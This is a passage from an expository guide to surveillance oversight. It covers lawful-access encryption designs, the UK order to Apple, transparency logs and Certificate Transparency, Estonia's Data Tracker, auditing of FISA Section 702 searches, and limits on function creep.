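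Access to messages sent before the warrant is much harder, because the copy has to contain the message in case a warrant comes later. Green and colleagues' solution needs encryption that opens only for someone who can prove a valid warrant is on the record. Cryptographers have no practical way to build it. So the best practical version protects the public well but can't give police the earlier messages when they learn of a plot only after the attack.

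| Design | What one more target costs the state | Opens earlier messages? | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | A court order and two agencies' cooperation | Yes, if recorded | All devices, if someone steals both sets of key parts |
| Silent participant | Almost nothing | No | All users' future messages, if someone takes over the company's directory |
| Crumple zones | A set price per message, after a large one-time cost | Yes, if recorded | Anyone a rich government chooses, and more people as computing gets cheaper |
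| Abuse-resistant, future messages | A warrant that leaves a public trace | No | Anyone under an improper warrant |
| Abuse-resistant, past messages | A warrant that leaves a public trace | Yes, if recorded | Possibly everyone, if the unproven cryptography fails |

Of these, the abuse-resistant design for future messages seems the narrowest, since it limits both what a thief can take and what an honest agency can do. But it is complicated, and the objection about other governments still applies, since each could demand a version that accepts its own warrants.

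### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has tried to get access by ordering a company to provide it and letting the company decide how. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorize surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

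In early 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to ensure it could provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The government asked to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025.

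That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported a new order, issued in September. It applied only to users in Britain, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim.

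The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice, but on November 19, 2026, the tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that it had. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice (2026)*, they inferred that some of the press reports came from government-approved briefings, so hostile states would learn little from confirmation. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

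The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Apple disputes whether the act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than necessary. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and parts of it will be private.

A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" that Apple maintain its existing ability to help the police. With iCloud's standard protection, Apple holds the keys and can open an account when the law requires. With Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data stay on the user's devices, so Apple would presumably have to hold those keys again to maintain that ability. As of November 21, new British users still could not turn the feature on. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts but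 has not set a deadline.

The dispute shows two ways to measure how narrow an access system is. The government emphasizes how many accounts the police open, which may be only a few because each requires a warrant. Apple's customers also have to consider how many accounts could be opened. If Apple can open any British account, a hacker or a corrupt employee might be able to as well, even if the police obtain only 100 warrants a year. The reported change from a worldwide order to a British one reduced the number of people affected, but it came after pressure from the US government. A smaller country could not count on winning the same change for its citizens.

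The secrecy has also made outside scrutiny harder. US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

### The EU's search for a method

The European Commission is preparing a "technology roadmap" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully. It has not said it will propose a law to break encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*. A 15-member expert group first met in December 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for results.

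The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* requires that access methods be able to target specific people and data, come with oversight and remedies, and not undermine cybersecurity. The experts are to list the technical options, then assess each one, including the risk from hostile governments. If they take the cybersecurity condition literally and accept the argument of *Keys Under Doormats*, they may have to reject every design that changes how a service encrypts its users' messages.

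Critics doubt that the Commission will accept that answer. In May 2025 the Global Encryption Coalition's *Joint Letter European Internal Security Strategy* (2025) warned of the possible effect on end-to-end encryption. A blog post by CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, sympathized with the police but found that some of the plans conflict with core principles of cybersecurity. Ireland's presidency of the Council supports the Commission's wider plan for access to data, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026).

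The experts may also consider ways to get data without a company's cooperation, which could include hacking suspects' devices. Hacking leaves the encryption intact and usually takes work for each target, which limits how often police can use it, somewhat as the price does in a crumple zone. But it depends on security flaws that police have a reason to keep secret, and those flaws leave everyone else's devices vulnerable too. It can also be broad. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and collected messages from tens of thousands of phones. Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests, but the police had copied the messages before looking for suspects.

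## Recording every access in a log that cannot be quietly changed

The intruders in Athens could tap phones for months partly because Vodafone had not bought the system that tracks authorized taps. An ordinary log might not have stopped them either, since anyone who controls the computer can delete entries from it. A transparency log is an append-only public record in which outsiders can detect any later change or deletion without having to trust whoever keeps it.

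### How the log works

Suppose an agency logs four searches. It hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs, so entries 1 and 2 produce one new hash and entries 3 and 4 produce another. Hashing those two together gives one final hash, called the root, which the agency signs and publishes. Changing even one letter of an entry would change every hash computed from it, including the root.

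On Tuesday the agency adds entries 5 and 6, hashes them as a pair, and combines the result with Monday's root to get a new root. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, use a log of this shape to illustrate two proofs:

- **Inclusion.** To show that entry 4 is in Tuesday's log, the agency supplies the hash of entry 3, the hash of the first pair and the hash of the third pair. Anyone who has entry 4 can hash it, combine it with these three in turn, and check that the result is the published root.
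- **Extension.** To show that Tuesday's log only adds to Monday's, the agency supplies the hash of the third pair. Combining it with Monday's root must give Tuesday's root, which would not happen if the agency had altered or removed one of Monday's entries.

Doubling the size of a log adds only one hash to a proof of inclusion. For a log of *n* entries, the proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026). A proof for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

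### Showing different logs to different people

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose a police officer looked up his ex-wife's records without a good reason. His agency could show her a log that leaves out the search and show its auditor the complete one. Each log grows without deletions, so each passes both tests. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls this a split-view attack.

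If the woman and the auditor compared roots, they would find two different ones for the same moment, both signed by the agency, which would prove that it had cheated. An honest operator can't be framed this way, because nobody else can produce its signature. Chase and Meiklejohn proved that the logs used for website certificates have both properties, according to the survey *SoK* (2023).

Most people will never compare roots, so independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness records the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old. Readers then reject any root without enough witnesses' signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses. If a root needed only two signatures, the operator could have a different pair sign each of two conflicting logs. With three required, at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would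 refuse to do. Requiring four protects against one or two corrupt witnesses, because at least three would have to sign both logs.

A mathematical proof can miss this attack if it assumes the attack cannot happen. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes an earlier security proof that did this by treating the log as a trusted database shared by everyone. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) instead models which version of the log each person receives.

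### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of these logs, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. Organizations called certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm that an encryption key belongs to the site they are visiting. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained certificates that let them impersonate other organizations' websites. Work on Certificate Transparency began after this breach, and Google engineers submitted a draft standard in 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*.

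Certificate authorities now submit certificates to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, and major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

The logs have exposed serious failures. Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service, used it to find improper test certificates from an authority called Certinomis, according to ivision's *How does Certificate Transparency work*. Certinomis, which had many other problems, lost its trusted status in 2019. Three other authorities had already lost theirs after the logs revealed problems. The logs made the bad certificates much harder to hide, though they did not prevent them.

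The system also works at scale. It recorded 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), or about 1,400 a second. US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data in 2016, which the logs could record in about 20 seconds at that rate. The volume of surveillance requests is therefore no reason to leave them unlogged.

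Running a log has also become cheaper. The first log with a simpler design, known as Static CT, costs about $10,000 a year, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, and a small independent company has started running its own. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, scheduled its old logs to stop taking entries in November 2025 and to close in February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Most other operators have been slower to switch, and the new logs held only about 17% of entries in mid-2026. The Internet Archive keeps copies of retired logs, so a log's history can survive its closure (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*).

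People still make mistakes running the system. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that Chrome accepted two of Google's own logs 40 days late because someone had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Chrome, Firefox and Edge also stop enforcing the logging rule once the browser is 70 days out of date. This makes sense for websites because old browsers would otherwise stop working, but a surveillance system should refuse access when it can't check the log.

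### Logging sealed court orders

Certificates are public anyway, but a public list of surveillance orders would warn the suspects. US judges often seal these orders and forbid companies to tell customers about them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic version. It uses commitments, which are codes that hide a document but let its author prove its contents later. The warhead passport relies on the same idea.

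1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company supplies the data and posts a commitment and a proof that it gave only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that the order is the original one.

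Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their design, no judge's commitment would have matched the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

The courts could also publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without revealing any individual judge's count. Each judge splits their count into 12 shares, one for each regional court of appeals. The table shows a smaller version that uses three courts and keeps only the last two digits of every sum.

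| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 40 | 85 | 82 | 07 |
| Judge with 12 orders | 31 | 50 | 31 | 12 |
| Sum | 71 | 35 | 13 | 19 |

Each court sees only its own column and reveals only the sum. The three sums give the correct total of 19, but no court can tell what either judge contributed.

In a simulation, the 12 courts needed less than 20 seconds to add up figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the number of federal judges. Answering harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes with data from a few hundred judges. That would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

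The cryptography guarantees that the reported figures are added correctly, but the design assumes that judges report them honestly. A bigger gap is that an agency and a company could agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues propose that trial judges check that any evidence presented in court has the proper log entries. This is a reasonable safeguard for criminal cases, but much of what intelligence agencies collect never reaches a trial. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had earlier proposed similar proofs for secret intelligence rulings, but these also cover only recorded actions.

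### Decryption that leaves a trace

Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, tried to ensure that nobody could decrypt data without creating a log entry. As a teenager, he left his parents a sealed envelope with a note of where he was going. They could open it if he failed to come home, and he could see afterward whether they had. Encrypted data has no such seal, so nobody can tell whether a person who holds both the encrypted message and the key has decrypted it.

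Ryan's solution keeps the key inside a hardware device that stores the last root it accepted. To decrypt a message, an investigator must first add the request to the log. The investigator then gives the device the new root, a proof that the log includes the request, and a proof that the new log extends the old one. If both proofs are valid, the device decrypts the message and stores the new root.

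An investigator could try to defeat this by showing the device a private log. Ryan therefore has the device sign its stored root together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The value proves the signature is recent, and users can check that the root matches the log they see. If the authorities stop users from checking, Ryan advises assuming that the arrangement has broken down.

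The log can list the hash of each opened message, so that the sender can recognize it, or list only the number of messages investigators have opened. The second option protects investigations better, but individual victims cannot tell from the log that their messages were opened, so they cannot use it to support a complaint.

Splitting a key among several officials does not replace this kind of log, because the officials can use multiparty computation to decrypt anything together without being detected (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes encryption that forces anyone who decrypts a message to produce proof of having done so.

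Ryan's design depends on the device, which he suggests an international coalition of companies could build. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to commercial secure hardware can steal keys from it. Anyone who stole the decryption key from Ryan's device could decrypt data without leaving an entry in the log.

### Estonia's Data Tracker

Estonia's Data Tracker, on the state's online portal, lets people see which authorities have looked at their records in the government databases that have joined. Agencies can also use it to audit their own staff's queries, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate told Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, that the tool prevents violations as well as revealing them. A doctor curious about a neighbor's medical records, for example, knows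 that the neighbor can see the search.

The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate has punished several kinds of misuse. In 2020 it fined a police officer €48 for private searches in a police database, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*. A medical officer was also fined for searching out of curiosity, according to the law firm NJORD's *Protect your client, employee, and yourself*. In a reprimand, the inspectorate objected to a very large number of automated searches of the land register within a couple of days (Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate, 2024). The register is public, but it records who makes each search.

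These cases show that officials can trace misuse, but not that the victims noticed it in the tracker. Fines are typically €100 or less, so any deterrent effect must come mainly from fear of exposure.

Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the Chancellor of Justice revealed a much larger case, in which Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit had checked about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority. People could not see which authorities had requested their bank data through the state's enforcement register, which passes requests to banks. Logussov's *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seaduse* explains a bill that would require the register's users to join the tracker.

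A broader draft law would require state databases to join, with exceptions that agencies must justify. Only a small share had joined voluntarily by July 2026, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026).

Even a database connected to the tracker may reveal too little. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems* lists details that may be missing, including which fields someone searched, which employee ran the search and why. The finance ministry's IT center has asked for the tracker to cover lookups by officials as well as queries that travel over X-Road, the network that links state databases (RmIT's *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025)). This would matter most when employees misuse their own agency's records.

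### What a log misses, and what it gives away

A log records only access that goes through the system. In February 2024, hackers stole data on about 750,000 people, more than half of Estonia's population, through a flaw in pharmacy software. The Data Tracker generally doesn't cover private companies. Even when a log records a search, it can't show whether the official later photographed the screen or told a friend.

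A log also cannot show whether a search was justified. If an officer looks up an ex and enters a real case number, the entry will look much like any other. Software can check whether the person searched for is connected to the case, but an independent reviewer still has to examine a sample of the searches.

Somebody also has to read the log. Ayer found the bad certificates because he ran a service that looked for them, but most Estonians probably have little reason to check the tracker regularly. An operator could notify each person automatically and alert auditors to unusual numbers of searches, which would catch cases like the one in the land register.

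The hardest problem is that a log can expose an investigation. In a quiet district, a single new entry from the local judge might warn a gang. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting a judge sign as an unnamed member of a regional or national group. They also warn against publishing totals too often, because people could match a sudden rise to a particular case.

Designers can also delay disclosure. In Frankle and colleagues' system, the public can see when a seal is due to expire, so a court can't forget the order, although a judge can still refuse to unseal it. The Estonian bank-data bill exempts security agencies and lets other authorities delay, limit or refuse disclosure where the law allows. The agency that made the query decides whether an exception applies, which leaves room for abuse. A stricter rule would require a commitment and a review date even for hidden queries, and would require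 an independent body to approve each extension. The public could then count the queries still secret and see how long each had been hidden.

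## Choosing who audits the operators and the auditors

Anyone who reviews a log of searches closely enough to judge them also sees private information. An auditor could leak that information, use it for personal reasons, or become too friendly with the agency to report its mistakes. Appointing a second auditor to watch the first only moves this recursive oversight problem up a level. A designer has to end the chain of auditors without relying on one trusted person at the top.

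| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with opposed interests | Violations that a friendly auditor would excuse | Abuses that suit both sides |
| Courts | Searches and procedures that break the law | Whatever the operator doesn't tell the judge |
| Legislators | Widespread misuse and gaps in the law | Single abuses, and misuse that helps their own party |
| Randomly chosen cases | Common errors | Rare abuses |
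| Published statistics | Sudden growth | Whether a given search was justified |
| Notice to the person watched | Mistaken identity and personal grudges | Anything the operator may keep secret |
| Proofs that anyone can check | Altered records and broken technical rules | Bad reasons for a search, and searches outside the system |

Suppose an agency runs 5,000 searches and an auditor checks 500 at random. If 1% of the searches are improper, the auditor is more than 99% likely to find at least one of them. But if only one search is improper, such as an officer looking up an ex, the chance of finding it is 10%.

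Several checks work best together when they fail for different reasons. Three auditors who work from the same log will all miss a search that was left out of it, however careful they are.

### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, has one of the best-documented systems of layered oversight. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence without a court order for each person, and it requires US communications companies to hand over the data. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

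The government may not target Americans, a term that in this law includes permanent residents and many US companies. But it collects what Americans write to foreign targets, and FBI employees can search the FBI's share of the collection for an American's name or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting they will find some, and word the search so that it doesn't bring up much else.

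The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules once a year but does not approve each search. The Justice Department's National Security Division audits searches and must report every violation it finds to the court. The FBI also has its own auditors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department's inspector general and Congress review the program as well. Only the court and Congress are outside the executive branch.

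### Searches that broke the rules

The division's audits found no significant problems for several years. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many came from a tool that let employees search for a long list of names with a single justification. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its employees applied them, were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

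The violations continued. Those that the department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for:

- people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress.

FBI employees also mislabeled more than 60,000 searches in 2021. In over 90% of these cases, they failed to mark a search as being about an American, so the extra protections might not have applied. The law required a court order before the FBI read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. As of September 2021, the FBI had never asked for one. When the department reported that employees had made no crime-only searches about Americans in three months, the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

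The auditors and the FBI sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes frequent disputes between the FBI's lawyers and the National Security Division over basic definitions. It also describes poor communication that delayed reports to the court.

### Why the number of searches fell

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
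|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the increase in 2021 came from lists of search terms in one investigation of foreign hackers. The steep fall began late that year, after the FBI changed its software so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data when searching several databases at once. Until then, the data had been included unless they excluded it, so some people searched it without knowing. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for lists of 100 or more terms, and later for every search about an American.

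Witnesses gave DOJ OIG other reasons, including long forms, repeated questions from auditors, and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". Several officials worried that the FBI was now missing threats. None of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were personally reluctant to do so. Nobody has properly analyzed the causes, but the timing suggests that the new default setting prevented far more improper searches than earlier warnings and training had.

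The figures are also hard to interpret. ODNI counts each search term only once a year, however often the FBI uses it. But one person may account for ten terms, and if a list of 50 terms includes one American, all 50 count as searches for Americans.

In about August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main database that let employees pick out the people who had communicated with a target. The division's lawyers can see the database only when they watch employees use it. They decided that each use of the filter was a search. The database had kept no record of these searches, so nobody knows how many concerned Americans, and the published search totals presumably leave them out. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper record-keeping.

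The FBI's count of searches rose by 34% in 2025. However, The Record reported that the share returning any Section 702 data fell from 38% to 28%, which would mean that about 2,100 searches returned data in each year. Searches for evidence the government might have to give defendants or other parties in court also rose, from 113 to 1,081. The other three agencies with access roughly doubled their use of search terms about Americans, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025, so the FBI's figures no longer cover most of the searches.

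*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches that the FBI had identified as being about Americans. The FBI's own audit of searches from April 2020 through March 2021, which also covered other FISA data, found a rate of 82%. The newer figure is an improvement, but it can't include searches that employees mislabeled or the database failed to record.

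### The 2024 reforms and the 2026 expiry

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of the FBI's recent safeguards into law. The law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search about an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the deputy director to approve searches about politicians or journalists. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and required the Justice Department to audit every search about an American within 180 days.

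The same law added international drug trafficking to the program's purposes and extended the program to more kinds of companies. But in February 2025 the court rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drugs, because the NSA's and CIA's rules on Americans' information were not explicit enough. It approved an amended version in April.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI had carried out all the reforms to its searches and no longer appeared to be making improper searches on a large scale. But the review covered only one year and relied on the National Security Division's judgment of which searches were improper.

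Privacy advocates wanted more, and *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for EFF, called for a probable-cause warrant before the FBI could see Americans' information. A judge would then decide before the search, while an audit may come months after it. ODNI points out that a search collects no new data. A stronger objection is that the FBI would have no probable cause for searches that look for victims. In 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned. An exception for people who consent could cover many of these cases, and more than half of all the terms concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations.

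Congress was still divided when the law came up for renewal in April 2026. The House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress extended the law until April 30, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A second extension lasted until June 12.

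By then the dispute was no longer only about privacy. Democrats opposed another extension because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). Votes failed in both chambers, and the House went into recess with the law due to lapse at midnight on June 12. McDaniel explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that collection could continue until the court's yearly approval ran out.

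Under the 2024 law, the duty to audit every search was to end by April 20, 2026, so the audits could legally stop before the surveillance did. DOJ OIG urged the department to continue them anyway, and the FBI said it would keep working with the division on them. A designer should make the duty to audit last as long as anyone holds the data.

### How overseers lose their strength

An agency can weaken its auditors without abolishing them. The FBI's internal audit office has never been fully staffed, and it had more than a dozen vacancies during the inspector general's review. In March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would become part of another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The FBI also rejected a recommendation to record every request to search for politicians and journalists, including requests the deputy director did not approve.

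Relying on self-reporting is a related weakness. GAO (2026) examined FBI assessments, a different activity in which agents look into possible threats before opening a full investigation. The FBI relies on staff to report when they break the rules on assessments, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts violations.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to be more independent. It has five seats, at most three of which may go to one party, and it needs three members for a quorum. President Trump's dismissal of its Democratic members in January 2025 left it with one member. Two of them sued, and in May a federal judge ruled that the president had acted unlawfully. The government appealed, and the appeals court let the dismissals stand during the appeal.

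The board has still published some work, including a September 2025 report that the agencies had updated their policies to comply with a 2022 order on surveillance and privacy. But a board with one member can't produce a dissent, and allowing dissent is much of the reason for having members from both parties. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches about Americans. Nextgov reported that in April 2026 the board's only member backed the Section 702 powers.

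### Britain's commissioner

Britain gives its main surveillance auditor, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, more protection. The prime minister appoints a current or former senior judge to a three-year term, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. Both houses of Parliament must normally agree to remove a commissioner early, whereas the US president needed no such vote to dismiss the board's members.

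For the most intrusive powers, a minister issues a warrant and one of the commissioner's judges must approve it. The commissioner's inspectors then check how the agencies use their powers. Combining these roles gives the office legal authority and practical knowledge, but it means the inspectors review a system their own colleagues helped to authorize.

Agencies must report their errors to the commissioner, who publishes an annual account of them. Some errors are ordinary, such as a mistaken internet address that sends the police to an innocent person's home. Victims can easily recognize this kind of mistake, but it is hard to detect from statistics. The commissioner must tell the victim of an error if it caused significant harm and disclosure is in the public interest.

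Even this system depends on agencies being candid with their overseers. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held some people's data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019 because it lacked proper controls on storage and deletion. Senior MI5 officials had known of serious problems for years before they told the commissioner. Meanwhile, judges had approved warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked.

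### When each side inspects the other

Arms control avoids much of the regress because each country inspects the other. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. American inspectors had no reason to excuse a Russian violation, and Russia did not choose or pay them. Managed access limits how much the inspectors can spy. The main weakness is that either country can end the arrangement, as Russia did when it blocked the return of inspections in 2022.

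People under surveillance have no such power over their government, but the designer of a monitoring system can give someone the job of opposing the government on their behalf. The US surveillance court can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. In 2018 these experts proposed that FBI employees write down their reasons for each search about an American before seeing the results. The court endorsed the proposal, and a version of it is now law. Opposition parties could appoint some of a monitor's auditors, who would receive the security clearances they need.

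### A checklist for judging an audit

1. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditors? Neither the operator nor the official it answers to should be able to do any of these alone.
2. Can the auditors open the raw records and use the system themselves? This matters most, because auditors who see only what the operator has labeled or reported can't find what is missing.
3. Do they have enough technical skill to test the software? They should look for functions that leave no record, and run searches of their own to check that the log catches them.
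4. Can they stop the system, or the part that is breaking the rules, without the operator's consent? If only a court can do this, the auditors should be able to go to it directly.
5. Must they publish by a fixed date? Their report should say how many searches they checked, how they chose them, how many broke the rules, and which records the operator refused to show them.

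## Limiting the purpose and duration of monitoring by law

Auditors can check whether an operator follows its rules, but they can't stop a legislature from changing them. Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purposes for which people accepted it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defined it in *The concept of function creep* as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...". Each change looks like a small extension of what the system already does, but together they produce a different system, which people might have rejected if asked.

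An essay published by the AI Now Institute objected that definitions like this treat function creep as an exception. It argued that people should expect creep because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of such systems. Designers would be wise to expect it too, and to consider from the start who else will want the data.

### How scope grows

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways in which one decision can make a later, less welcome one more likely. Four of them apply well to monitors.

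The first is cost. Suppose a city is considering street cameras that erase their recordings every day, and could also buy a fuller system that keeps them and recognizes faces. In Volokh's invented example, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only the basic ones, and 60% want the full system. But 30% of the people who like either system think cameras cost too much.

| Voters | Full system at once | Basic cameras | Later upgrade, at no extra cost |
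|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Want only basic cameras | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Want the full system | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favor | 42% | 56% | 60% |

The full system would lose a direct vote, but it passes in two steps even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The 14% who voted for only basic cameras helped bring about the full system they opposed. The US watchlist was similarly easy to expand to cartels because the database and the border computers already existed.

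A law can also change attitudes, because people who are unsure about a question tend to assume that existing practice is acceptable. They may also remember the reason for the law as broader than it was. Voters who accepted cameras that photograph only drivers running red lights might later remember the reason as being that the government may record anything in public. Volokh expected this effect to be greatest on complicated subjects where few people have firm views, and monitoring is often such a subject.

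Small steps can escape notice because voters, journalists and legislators focus on large changes, and people who oppose a minor one risk looking like extremists. Courts may not help much. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that privacy law usually covers only harms above some threshold, which leaves out many small losses.

Finally, a new program creates people with an interest in its growth, such as the agency's staff and the companies that sell it equipment.

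None of this makes expansion inevitable. Volokh himself noted that societies accept police departments even though some have led to police states. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want basic ones and 30% want the full system, and cost doesn't affect their views, the middle group can vote with those who want the full system to install basic cameras, then with those who want none to block the upgrade. Someone who predicts that limited monitoring will expand should therefore be able to name the mechanism and the people whose decisions it would change. Expansion can also be sensible if a limited system works well and the public knowingly chooses to extend it.

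Volokh also pointed out that people can block a useful first step because they fear the second. A firm legal limit may therefore help supporters of monitoring as well as its critics, because people can accept a narrow system with less worry about what will follow.

### Purpose limitation and data minimization

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR, contains the best-known legal brakes on function creep.

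- **Purpose limitation.** Organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Data minimization.** The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
- **Storage limitation.** Organizations may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

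A designer can test a statement of purpose by asking a stranger which of several possible searches it rules out. "Preventing crime" would rule out almost none, while "finding orders for the listed pathogen sequences" would rule out most. To test for data minimization, the designer can remove one field of data at a time and see whether the monitor still works. A DNA screener, for example, does not need a customer's name to compare an ordered sequence with the listed ones.

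The GDPR's purpose limitation has wide exceptions. Article 5 treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The GDPR also allows an incompatible use if the person consents or if a necessary and proportionate law authorizes it. Because a legislature can pass such a law, purpose limitation restrains it much less than it restrains a company or an agency.

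A separate EU directive on police data lets police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorizes the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* finds that the principle's meaning in criminal investigations is unclear. It also notes a basic conflict between the principle, which aims to limit the combining and reuse of data, and data-driven policing, which depends on both.

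### What the EU's highest court has allowed

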